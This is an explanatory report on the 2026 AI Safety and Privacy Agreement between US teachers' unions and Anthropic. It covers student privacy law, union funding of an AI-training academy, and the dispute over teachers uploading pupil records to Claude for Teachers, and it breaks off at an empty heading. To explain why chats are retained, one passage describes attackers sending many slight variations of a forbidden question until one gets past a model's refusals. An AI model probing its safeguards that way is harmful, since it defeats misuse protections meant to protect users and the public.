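# The AI Safety and Privacy Agreement for Schools between US Teachers' Unions and Anthropic

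## The parties, the product and the law on student data

The AI Safety and Privacy Agreement for Schools is a contract in which Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, accepts ten principles on student data, AI safety and the authority of teachers. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced it on 10 November 2026. It took effect that day and also applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts, as Modan reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026).

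### The parties and the product

The AFT, led by Randi Weingarten, is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, according to *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* (Bonk, 2026). It says it has 1.875 million members, including teachers, school staff, college faculty, public employees and nurses. The UFT, led by Michael Mulgrew, has 200,000 members. Both figures appear in *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which retells the AFT's announcement.

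Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's formal counterparty in the agreement is the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body whose founding partners are the two unions, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's product for schools is Claude for Teachers, a version of Claude for verified educators in US schools, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* help page, these educators can use it free until 30 July 2028, and students may not use it.

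### What happens to a teacher's prompt

Suppose a teacher wants comments on a seventh-grader's essay and pastes it into Claude together with the pupil's name and reading scores. That text is the prompt. It travels in encrypted form to a data centre, where the model computes a reply. No AI service can work without this step, which engineers call processing. (Contracts use the word more widely, so that it also covers collecting, storing and organising data.)

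The company then stores the conversation so that the teacher can come back to it. Claude for Teachers runs on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. On such commercial plans, the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then clears it from its systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists exceptions with longer retention periods. Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check chats against the company's usage policy. If they flag a chat, Anthropic may hold the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A teacher who clicks the thumbs-down button sends the company data that it keeps for five years.

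People may also read a flagged chat. Anthropic describes the procedure for its most capable models in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, no employee can open a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when the safety systems flag it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Training is a separate use of the same text. The company gathers conversations into a dataset and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic does this with conversations from consumer accounts if the user allows it, and may then keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years. Withdrawing permission stops future training on that user's data, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the data stays in models already trained. For schools, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12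 Terms of Service* rule out training on prompts or replies.

A company can therefore keep a promise not to train on the essay and still store it for years. Promises not to train and promises to limit storage guard against different harms. A trained model can memorise passages and reproduce them to strangers, and nobody can delete one essay from finished weights the way they can delete a file. Stored text can be stolen, disclosed under a court order or read by human reviewers, whether or not anyone trains on it. In October 2026 hackers stole the personal data of millions of California students in a breach involving Educational Testing Service, a testing company, according to a report listed on Education Week's *Student Privacy* page.

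AI companies have reason to keep text for detecting misuse, separately from training. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. For this reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for its strongest models since June 2026, even for most business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. Under its school contract, Anthropic must delete a district's data within 30 days after the district leaves, unless the law requires storage, a dispute is pending, or the company needs the data "to combat harmful use of the Services". The help page for teachers mentions only the exception for storage required by law.

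### FERPA and the "school official"

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), schools' two central duties are to let parents see their children's education records and not to release those records without a parent's written consent unless an exception applies. An education record is any material that contains information directly related to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains.

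Asking every parent before each use of a software service would be impractical, so companies rely on the exception for "school officials". In 2008 the Department of Education opened it to contractors and other outsiders who take over a school's services or functions, through a rule in the Federal Register, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists four conditions:

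- The company does work for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
- The school has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses identifiable information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and observes the limits on passing it on.
- The company fits the definition of a school official with a "legitimate educational interest" that the school or district gives in its annual notice of FERPA rights.

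The school or district can grant this status because it holds the records and issues the notice. A teacher who signs up alone can grant it only if the district has delegated that power. Anthropic's terms address this by requiring whoever accepts them, who may be a single teacher, to warrant that they have authority to designate Anthropic as a school official and to promise not to enter student data without it. The company's help page tells teachers who lack this authority to leave out anything that identifies a student. Compliance in an individual account therefore depends largely on whether the teacher knows the district's rules.

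Direct control is the hardest condition for a school to demonstrate. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a digital-rights group, pointed out that a school can hardly claim control over data if the vendor can rewrite its privacy policy on its own. Anthropic may change its K-12 terms on 30 days' notice, but an addendum for public schools and districts requires both sides to agree in writing to material changes during a current order. The addendum does not cover individual teachers' accounts. The part of the contract specifically about data is more stable for everyone, because Anthropic may amend it only where changes in data protection law require it.

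The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that parents and students cannot sue a school under FERPA. Instead, an office in the Department of Education investigates complaints. The ultimate penalty is the school's loss of federal money, even if a company mishandled the data.

### De-identified data

FERPA protects information that identifies a student. A school may release records without consent once it has de-identified them by removing direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, which are details that together single out a child. *Student Privacy and Online Educational Services*, the U.S. Department of Education's 2014 guidance, applies the same reasoning to metadata, the technical traces of how someone uses a service. A company may use metadata without identifiers for its own purposes unless its agreement with the school forbids it.

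De-identification works tolerably well for a log of clicks and session times, but much less well for what teachers type into a chatbot. An essay about a family's eviction, or a behaviour plan for the only pupil in a grade who uses a wheelchair, can identify a child even with every name removed. Anthropic's school contract excludes de-identified data from its definition of student data if nobody can reasonably link the data to a person, and the company promises not to try to make that link. The contract's ban on training still covers all prompts and replies, identifiable or not, which is more protection than FERPA gives.

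### Controllers, processors and the contract between them

A data processing agreement is a contract stating what a company may do with the data it handles for a customer, how it must protect that data and when it must delete it. FERPA does not require one under its exception for school officials. The Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions*, archived in 2020, lists a written agreement as a requirement only for other exceptions, such as those for studies and audits. But without a contract, a district would struggle to show that it controls how the company uses the data.

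Such agreements divide responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. These roles come from European data protection law and now appear in many American contracts. In Anthropic's version, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic may use personal data only to provide or maintain the service. It may not sell the data, use them for targeted advertising or build a profile of a student for its own purposes. It must report a security breach within 48 hours. The customer may audit Anthropic, normally no more than once a year and at the customer's expense.

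The distinction explains why using school data for training is so contested. A company that improves its own models with a school's data is pursuing its own purpose, so it is no longer acting only as a processor. Storing chats for safety is hard to classify for a similar reason, because the company decides which chats to flag and how long to keep them.

On its help page, Anthropic tells a teacher who opens an individual account that "you are the 'Controller'" of the data submitted. Under FERPA, however, the school is responsible for its records, regardless of the role a contract assigns to one of its employees.

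### Children under 13, and New York's law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 applies to companies directly. An online service that is aimed at children under 13, or that knows a user is under 13, must obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, published amendments to its rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. A service now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission stated that disclosure for AI training is not integral. Companies must also adopt a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

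Under long-standing Commission guidance, a school may consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education. Schools had hoped for clarity on this, and the Commission had proposed writing it into the rule, but left it out in 2025, so the practice still rests on guidance.

COPPA covers information that a company collects online from children. Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so when a teacher pastes in a nine-year-old's essay, FERPA may apply but COPPA probably doesn't. COPPA matters more for products that children use themselves. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Anthropic signed, lists both laws among those a company must follow.

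Many states add their own rules. In New York, where the UFT's members work, Education Law 2-d has barred the sale or commercial use of identifiable student data since 2014. A company that receives this data must have a written contract stating how it will use the data and what will happen to the data when the contract ends. State regulations require the company to report a breach to the district within seven days. They also count using student data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose. This comes close to banning the use of student data for AI training, though the wording may not cover a product sold only to teachers. The law also protects teachers' and principals' performance review data.

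### What the law leaves open

Congress and New York's legislature passed these three laws well before generative AI reached classrooms. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that AI tools in schools "may raise novel issues" for student privacy. One such issue is whether a saved chat about a pupil's essay is an education record under FERPA. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that marks students give one another are not education records, at least until the teacher enters them in a gradebook, because until then nobody "maintains" them. The Court had in mind files in a records room. It declined to decide whether the law protects grades on individual assignments once students have handed them in. A chat stored on a company's server for months looks more like a filed record than a mark called out in class does, but parents cannot sue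 under FERPA, so courts seldom get the chance to interpret it.

It is also unsettled how much a company may see and keep on its own initiative before the school loses direct control. The trade publication VKTR argues that a promise of "no training" or "short retention" is not enough, since the school must still show control, a legitimate educational interest and limits on redisclosure. That seems a correct reading of the four conditions, none of which mentions training.

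The unions said they turned to contracts because schools lacked "any meaningful federal and state rules" on AI, as the AFT put it in its September 2026 announcement of an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because FERPA, COPPA and state laws like New York's bind schools and AI companies whatever the technology. The claim is fairer if it refers only to federal rules written for AI. In August 2026 the Department of Education issued guidance on classroom technology that suggests five questions for school leaders to ask about a tool, such as what learning problem it solves. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools and Annual Update* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) stresses that this guidance is not binding. The Department's annual letter on student privacy, issued at about the same time, mentioned outside technology but focused more on parental consent to student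 surveys.

Federal enforcement has been moving towards other disputes. AASA, the school superintendents' association, reports in its notice *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement* that a recent Justice Department opinion on FERPA deals with the disclosure of school records to parents. Klein reported in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) that by 3 December 2026 the Trump administration had withdrawn more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including Biden-era guidance on AI bias in schools.

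## 2023 to May 2026: the unions work with AI companies, then ask for limits

### First dealings with technology companies

On 11 December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the federation of 60 American unions to which the AFT belongs, announced a partnership on AI. Their joint statement (Microsoft, 2023) set three goals: to teach union leaders and workers about AI, to let workers give feedback directly to Microsoft's developers, and to promote public policy on skills, such as more apprenticeships. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for future organising by AFL-CIO unions, with a commitment to respect employees' right to join them and bargain collectively. The AFT and Microsoft agreed only to "explore" joint projects in career and technical education. The statement contained no commitments on student data.

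The AFT had already made deals with smaller firms. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critical chronology addressed to the union's members, lists an October 2023 agreement that gave teachers free trials of GPTZero, a program for detecting AI-written text. In June 2024 a 67-member committee produced guidance for teachers, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*. It said technology should never replace human interaction, but teachers had to adapt to it and integrate it into their work. The chronology criticizes the committee for concentrating on curriculum and neglecting working conditions.

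A month later, in a resolution passed at its convention, the AFT asked for "a union seat at the table" in the making of AI rules and policies, and said it would work with technology developers and others on ethical standards for AI. The resolution gave the union's leaders some mandate to negotiate standards with companies, but did not mention taking money from them. By August 2024, when the AFT and Microsoft held a three-day symposium on AI in education, the union had acknowledged that Microsoft was paying for part of its work on AI, but it did not publish the sum. The union's work with OpenAI began that autumn, after Weingarten met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

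### The National Academy for AI Instruction

The two unions and the three companies announced the Academy on 8 July 2025. Roy Bahat, who heads Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in machine-learning start-ups, proposed it. Bahat also teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and pays dues to an AFT local there. He had studied the centres where unions train cooks and building workers, and in January 2025 he pitched Weingarten a version for teachers. OpenAI signed its agreement with the unions on 10 June, according to its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025).

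The AFT announced a budget of $23 million but did not say in the announcement who would pay what. OpenAI says it is giving $10 million over five years, made up of $8 million in funding and $2 million in engineering help, computing and technical guidance. Gecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*, that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over the same period. Anthropic is giving $500,000, which an AFT spokesman said covered only the first year, according to *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy* (CBS News, 2025). These sums add up to $23 million, so the announced budget includes OpenAI's help in kind but nothing from Anthropic after the first year. Anthropic's contribution is about 2 per cent of the total.

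With this money the Academy aims to train 400,000 educators by 2030, about a tenth of American teachers, through workshops and online courses. That is less than $60 per educator, including the cost of a training centre in the UFT's Manhattan headquarters and others elsewhere. OpenAI also promised course developers early use of its education products and credits for building their own tools. Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) noted that the companies would obtain a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to classrooms.

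The AFT's announcement describes the Academy as led by the union together with "a coalition of public and private stakeholders", and names only one board member, Bahat. More is public about who controls the teaching. Educators design and lead the sessions, the unions own the resulting material, and trainers may use any company's tools. In the AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation’s classrooms?* (2026), John Holleran, an instructor at the Academy, says that the companies take no part in developing course content, though their representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and collect feedback. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. Holleran and Weingarten both work for the union side, and according to the chronology, nobody had published the contracts as of 2025.

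It is unclear how many teachers the Academy has trained. In mid-November 2026, its page on the AFT's lesson-sharing site Share My Lesson, *National Academy for AI Instruction*, still gave the target of 400,000 but no count of people trained. The sessions that journalists attended were small. About 50 educators came to a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio in September 2025. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reported that another 50 or so came to UFT headquarters on 18 March 2026 to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. A photo caption in that article calls the March session the Academy's first, although the AFT had planned to begin teaching in autumn 2025. Webinars may have reached many more people, but the target requires an average of 80,000 teachers a year.

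### Weingarten's reasons and her critics

Weingarten has said that the unions approached the companies first. She discussed a partnership in 2023 with Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and later contacted OpenAI so that the training would not depend on one company's products. Her main reason was that schools had little money for training and the technology industry had plenty. She told Gecker that nobody else was offering to help.

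She also had a political reason. In a letter to members on the day of the launch, published by the AFT (2025), she cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education and an attempt in that summer's budget legislation to block AI regulation for a decade. "No one is going to help us but us," she wrote. She argued that AI was already in schools and that if teachers stayed away, others would decide how to use it. *United States* (2025), an article by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, reports that she compared AI to a GPS, which helps a driver who stays in control, rather than to a driverless car.

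She was less friendly towards the companies than the launch suggested. At a labour conference in January 2024 she had said that education technology firms once tried to replace teachers, failed, and then realised that they needed teachers to make money. On this account, the two sides had stopped fighting because they needed each other. The partnership also gave the AFT a working relationship with three AI companies before the union had any binding terms to put to them.

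The launch letter conceded that members had "legitimate concerns" about technology companies' role in education. The chronology made a detailed case against the partnership. Its author argued that the 2024 resolution could hardly count as permission to accept company money, and that the AFT did not need the money. The union had collected $220 million in dues in the year to July 2024, ended that year with a $3 million surplus and held $60 million in investments. It had also given up outside money before. The AFT took more than $7 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the arrangement after members objected to the foundation's approach to school reform. The author wanted the union to refuse all donations from education technology companies.

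These figures show that the AFT could have paid for some training itself, though $23 million is well beyond one year's surplus. The chronology makes a weaker case that Microsoft may have secretly funded the $200,000 in technology grants that the AFT gave to 11 school districts in 2024. The evidence is that the grant programme's wording changed after the Microsoft partnership began, and the author concedes that this proves nothing.

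Outside the union, Robin Lake, director of the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group, warned that the training schemes were "run by companies that have a stake". The larger National Education Association accepted much less, a $325,000 grant from Microsoft, and its policy director said it had tailored the partnership "very surgically" because it knew what a company could gain. At the San Antonio workshop, one teacher asked whether AI would replace them, while others were delighted with illustrated flashcards in two languages and reading passages rewritten for each pupil's level. The later negotiations tested whether company money weakens a union's bargaining position.

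### The ten-point programme of May 2026

On 27 May 2026, at the National Press Club in Washington, Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, proposed a ten-point programme for schools:

1. No screens, including online tests, from pre-kindergarten through second grade, unless there is a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs.
2. No student-facing AI, meaning AI that pupils use themselves, in elementary schools. Educators must supervise it in later grades. A total ban on "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until at least age 16.
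3. Active learning through projects and practical work in every grade, with new ways of judging schools to match.
4. A solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civic engagement.
5. Attention to the basic needs and well-being of students and their families, for example through schools that also offer health and social services.
6. Protection of intellectual property and academic freedom, and support for educators in deciding how to use technology in their own classrooms.
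7. A "gold standard" for safety and privacy when schools use AI. Providers that cannot meet it should not be eligible to serve schools.
8. A research consortium, independent of the technology industry's money, to study teaching methods and the effects of AI and screens on students.
9. Adequate state and federal funding, protected from losses to AI and to vouchers, which pay for private schooling with public money.
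10. A "tech tax" on large technology companies to help pay for the harm AI causes, such as lost jobs.

Several of these points are long-standing union demands that have little to do with AI. Most of the new restrictions are in the first two points and apply to pupils. A second-grade teacher could still use Claude to plan a lesson, and a tenth-grade class could use it under supervision. Weingarten said she was "not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire".

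The AFT's texts differ slightly on the age limit for the chatbot ban. The speech says until at least 16 and the union's press release, *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*, says under 16, but its campaign page, *10 Point Plan* (2026), says "through age 16", which would add a year. Weingarten named no rate for the tax, but suggested that it could apply to earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported that it was not clear at the time whether the tax would be limited to companies that develop AI.

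The AFT was already bargaining over one of the demands, privacy. Weingarten said the union was using the Academy, which was set up to train teachers, to negotiate a binding agreement between American schools and any provider of AI services to educators or students. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which funded the Academy, had agreed "in principle" to the union's main tenets, she said, but had signed nothing final. She told Sparks that they were slow to commit because they would have to change their products.

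Her speech also called for a ban on companies that refused the standard. The AFT has no power to impose a ban, so the threat depended on persuading school districts, which choose what they buy, and states and Congress, which make the law. The demand led to the Standard, which Microsoft signed in September 2026 after what the AFT described as "months of intense negotiations".

### What had changed since 2025

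*In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) contrasted the speech with the union's partnership less than a year earlier to bring more AI into classrooms. The union's position did change, but more for pupils than for teachers. The AFT kept the Academy and its funding, and Weingarten still wanted teachers to master AI. In 2025 she had mainly asked who would control the technology in schools, and by May 2026 she was also asking whether young children should use it at all.

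Much of Weingarten's evidence concerned screens in general. She cited an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath of fourth- and eighth-graders' results in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of reading and mathematics. In his analysis, scores rose steadily until states adopted digital technology on a large scale, then fell, often sharply. Weingarten acknowledged that correlation is not causation, but said that Horvath cited research finding the same pattern across countries, grades and subjects. The effect of the technology is still hard to isolate. By her account, laptops spread through schools in the 2010s and the pandemic sped this up, but smartphones and school closures could have lowered scores in the same years.

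She cited a survey of 3,000 teachers in which 88 per cent said their students' attention spans were getting shorter. She added, however, that according to the cognitive scientist Dan Willingham, students can probably still pay attention but are less willing to, because schoolwork seems dull beside the quick rewards they get online. This makes the problem look more reversible. She mentioned two signs that schools could reverse it. Library checkouts in Dallas rose 24 per cent in the first year of a ban on phones during the school day, and Los Angeles had just prohibited screens in kindergarten and first grade.

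She also cited Sweden's return to printed textbooks, Italy's renewed emphasis on handwriting, and research in Estonia that had associated more screen time among young children with weaker language skills. The Swedish and Italian decisions show that other governments share the concern, but they aren't evidence of how much harm screens did.

Very little of this evidence is about generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 (the speech wrongly says 2024), long after schools had begun handing out laptops. For AI, Weingarten relied on cognitive offloading, the idea that a student who gets an answer from a chatbot skips the work that would have taught the skill. This is plausible, and many teachers see it happening, but she cited no study measuring it in schoolchildren. Her eighth point asked for research on such effects, so the proposed ban on AI in elementary schools was a precaution.

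Teachers had similar concerns. Shen (2026) reported in Education Week that participants at an Academy workshop that month liked AI for planning lessons but worried that it would undermine students' critical thinking. At the March session, teachers of disabled students had struggled to give an AI agent enough detail to be useful without exposing a child's identity. They said they often could not tell which data a tool might use to identify someone, and New York City's schools had not yet issued the formal guidance due in March. One third-grade teacher had switched from ChatGPT to Claude over privacy concerns, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance.

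Weingarten also received advice from others. Alex Kotran, chief executive of the AI education group aiEDU, joined closed-door roundtables on the programme at her invitation, according to aiEDU's *Mid-Year Impact Report* (2026).

Meanwhile, local unions were starting to bargain over AI with the school districts that employ their members. The AFT's affiliate in St Paul, Minnesota, had recently won contract language on AI, and Weingarten expected the subject to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year. These contracts bind the district but not the companies that store pupils' data, which helps explain why the AFT wanted a separate agreement with the companies.

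Sparks (2026) reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* that delegates at the AFT's July 2026 convention adopted the programme and voted to seek AI protections in labour contracts. The union was still negotiating with the companies over privacy at the time.

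## July and August 2026: Claude for Teachers and the dispute over student records

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers on 14 July 2026, while it was negotiating with the AFT over student privacy. Teachers could sign up without their school or district, and the launch post encouraged them to give Claude data about their classes. Critics objected that most teachers had no authority to share that data. By the end of August, Anthropic had rewritten its examples and opened a version for districts.

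### The product

At launch, any adult employee of an American K-12 school or district could apply, including aides, librarians and administrators. Applicants needed a school email address and had to send proof of employment, such as a staff ID, contract or pay stub, to Goodstack, a company that checks eligibility for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*, the check usually takes less than a day, and at most three days. Teachers may use Claude in the meantime, but the K-12 terms do not apply until the check is complete, so a pupil's essay pasted in before then lacks the protections that the product advertises.

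Reimers describes failing Goodstack's check in *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*. She runs professional development at TCEA, an association of Texas educators, and could not show that she worked for a school. She advises teachers to find out who will receive their employment documents, and how long they will be kept, before uploading them.

The main addition to ordinary Claude is a link to Learning Commons, formerly the education arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Its database holds the academic standards of all 50 states, which list what students should learn in each grade. It also breaks each standard into smaller skills, in the order students usually learn them. When a teacher asks for a lesson on multiplying fractions, Claude can look up the state's standard and the skills students need first. It can also draw on two widely used curricula, Illustrative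 Mathematics and OpenSciEd.

Anthropic and Learning Commons also wrote "skills", packages of instructions and reference material that guide Claude through one kind of task. One of the two launch skills drafts lesson plans, and the other adapts a lesson to different levels. Learning Commons says the second produces a plan for the teacher and three separate worksheets. In August the companies added a skill for preparing to teach an upcoming lesson and another for writing short checks of pupils' understanding, at first only in mathematics.

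Teachers can also connect Claude to outside services. The launch post named nine, including ASSISTments, which supplies automatically scored math problems, and TeachFX, which gives teachers feedback on recordings of their lessons. Anthropic's K-12 terms disclaim responsibility for features that third parties provide through Claude. This appears to cover these services, so a school would have to check the terms of each one.

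The product includes two AI agents. Claude Code writes and runs software, and Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer and can repeat a task on a schedule. In Anthropic's example, a teacher has Claude review the day's exit tickets (short answers that pupils hand in at the end of a lesson) at 4 p.m. every day and adapt the next day's plan. Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, described a more ambitious use to Chalkbeat, whose story appears in KEYT's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers*. A teacher could give Claude a student's past assessments and assignments, and Claude could write individual lesson plans overnight. Such an agent is most useful when it has a whole folder of records, but that access also means a mistake about permission exposes the most children.

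*Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) reports differing views of the product's teaching value. Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried its lesson-planning prompt and saw nothing that OpenAI or Google did not already offer. Dylan Kane, a mathematics teacher in Colorado who had used other versions of Claude but not this one, said such tools help skilled teachers a little and risk "de-skilling" new ones. Sandra Liu Huang, the president of Learning Commons, replied that her organisation's internal research with Anthropic had found language models more useful when they could consult its database. Anthropic also announced a pilot in Detroit's public schools to study the product's effect on teachers' well-being and practice, though this would not directly show whether pupils learn more.

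### The free offer and its rivals

Educators who registered by 30 June 2027 would get a year's free access, and Anthropic later extended that period into 2028. Bent said his team had no revenue goals and hoped to keep the product free. Privacy advocates suspected Anthropic of using a familiar sales method: getting teachers used to a free product, then selling their district a contract.

OpenAI entered this market before Anthropic, launching ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, initially free through June 2027. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) announced controls for district administrators from launch and a first group of districts with nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. The company has since extended free access through June 2028, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*.

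Google offers its AI model, Gemini, free inside Google Classroom to every school that uses its education software (Google, *New Gemini tools for students and educators*). Another Google feature analyses pupils' progress using the assignments and grades already in Classroom. Microsoft includes a lesson-planning assistant called Teach in its Copilot app for education customers at no extra charge, and in June 2026 it announced that Teach could produce whole unit plans (Microsoft, 2026). Google and Microsoft were adding AI to software that schools already had, whereas Anthropic asked individual teachers to open new accounts.

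The AFT was working on privacy standards with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not with Google, one of the largest suppliers of classroom software. Utah's state education board had recently agreed to bring Google's Gemini to every K-12 school in the state.

### Privacy promises at launch

Anthropic promised never to train its models on conversations in verified teacher accounts. It said a K-12 data processing agreement protected student information in line with FERPA. It also said it was working with the AFT to align its terms and practices with the "gold standards" the union was developing. The launch post quoted Weingarten as saying it was important that Anthropic was "committing to these principles" in the new product.

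Anthropic's product page, *Claude for K-12 teachers*, made the stronger claim that the product was "Built to the privacy standard set by the American Federation of Teachers". But the union was still negotiating that standard in July, and no company had signed it. A teacher could easily have taken the sentence to mean that the AFT had checked the product against a finished standard.

On the product page, Anthropic also promised "a defined SLA" (service-level agreement) for deleting conversations that contain student data. But under the K-12 data processing agreement, while an account is active, Anthropic will delete the data on request, or give the customer tools to do so, "within a reasonable time period". The agreement's 30-day deadline applies only after the contract ends.

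The AFT nevertheless defended the product, praising its plain-language terms, ban on training and exclusion of students, according to Straight Arrow's *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid*. These features did not settle whether a teacher could lawfully give Claude a pupil's records, which became the main point of dispute.

### The dispute over class data

The original launch post suggested that teachers give Claude their rosters, diagnostic results, attendance records and notes so that it could work out where students stood. Anthropic has since removed the passage, but MeriTalk SLG's *Anthropic Launches AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* describes what it said. A video in Anthropic's tutorial *Claude for Teachers in action* showed a high school teacher giving Claude a folder of scores, attendance and grouping notes. The product page quoted praise from a teacher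 who had entered student assessment data, and another testimonial mentioned notes from IEP meetings, where staff and parents plan a disabled student's education.

Mark Racine, a former technology leader in Boston's public schools, told Langreo that Anthropic had decided to "completely skip over the role of district leaders". He said districts were trying to make teachers hesitate before uploading data to outside tools, while the company was encouraging the opposite. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, a non-profit that advises educators, pointed out that FERPA binds schools, so a company cannot make itself compliant just by saying it is. A district must decide which exception to the consent rule applies, and teachers can very rarely make that decision themselves.

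Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, argued that individual accounts do not meet FERPA's requirement of direct control. If only the teacher has signed up, the district has no contract through which to control the data. Her objection is strong when the district does not know about the account, but weaker when it has approved the product and authorised its teachers to accept the terms, which FERPA does not forbid.

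Joe Phillips, a school district technology leader, blocked the product. In *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*, he explained that his district handles an upload to an unapproved service as it would a data breach, though he acknowledged that the upload may not meet the legal definition of one. Staff must find out which employees opened accounts, which pupils the files concerned and whether the company can prove that it deleted the files. He objected that a teacher could cause all this while using the product exactly as the advertising showed. He called Claude one of the best AI models available and welcomed the promise not to train on teachers' conversations, but said the first question was whether the teacher should have disclosed the data at all.

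Phillips also accused AI companies of using teachers to sell to districts. He said they recruit hundreds of teachers with free accounts, then offer the district paid controls over accounts it never asked for. Anthropic's launch fitted this description fairly well, since the free product had no district controls and Anthropic referred administrators who wanted them to its discounted plan for non-profit organisations. Phillips said that Google and OpenAI had consulted him and other district leaders before their launches.

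OpenAI's product only partly avoids the problem. A single teacher can create a ChatGPT for Teachers workspace and accept its student data agreement by ticking a box, and OpenAI advertises the workspace for use with student data. The product's advantage in July was that a district could take over those accounts.

Riley suggested in Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?* that Anthropic might want the records because AI companies are "addicted to datasets". The K-12 terms forbid training on the records, so a desire for training data is a poor explanation. His criticism of a quiz in the free AI course that accompanied the product was better founded. The quiz made teachers responsible for complying with FERPA, although the law applies to schools and districts. He asked how Weingarten could call this a gold standard.

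Anthropic first answered that teachers should follow district policy and that a district version was coming. On 21 July it added a sentence to the launch post saying that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product, but it left the examples in place. Three days later, *Anthropic Launches Free “Claude for Teachers” AI Tool* (Maher, Smith and Zittoun, 2026), a note by school lawyers in Connecticut, still listed rosters and attendance records among the suggested uploads. The lawyers warned districts that teachers might already be signing up and needed clear rules.

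On 28 August Anthropic replaced the examples in its launch post, which now suggests "de-identified diagnostics, exit tickets, and notes" and no longer mentions rosters or attendance. The company said that the product can process student records but that using identifiable information "requires authorization from the school or district", and that it had changed the examples to make this clearer. Anthropic's revised tutorial omits the video about the folder of class data but keeps the one in which Claude reviews a TeachFX lesson recording, which may well contain pupils' names and voices.

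The change was more than a clarification. Most teachers could not lawfully follow the July example on their own authority. They can follow the August example if they remove identifying details properly, but they have to do that work themselves. Cassie Creswell of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy said it takes very little information to re-identify someone, and that leaving this task to teachers was unfair to them.

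Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, shows how the task can go wrong. One teacher uploads information about the reading programmes she uses with different groups, including one for pupils with a particular form of dyslexia. Someone else uploads a pupil's essay about a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and the writing shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher of the same pupils then asks for a letter to support a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a trip to Maine. Even if none of these texts names the child, together they may reveal who it is. Studies have shown AI models making such connections in other anonymised data, though Sparks found no research that used student data.

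### A class roster under the K-12 terms

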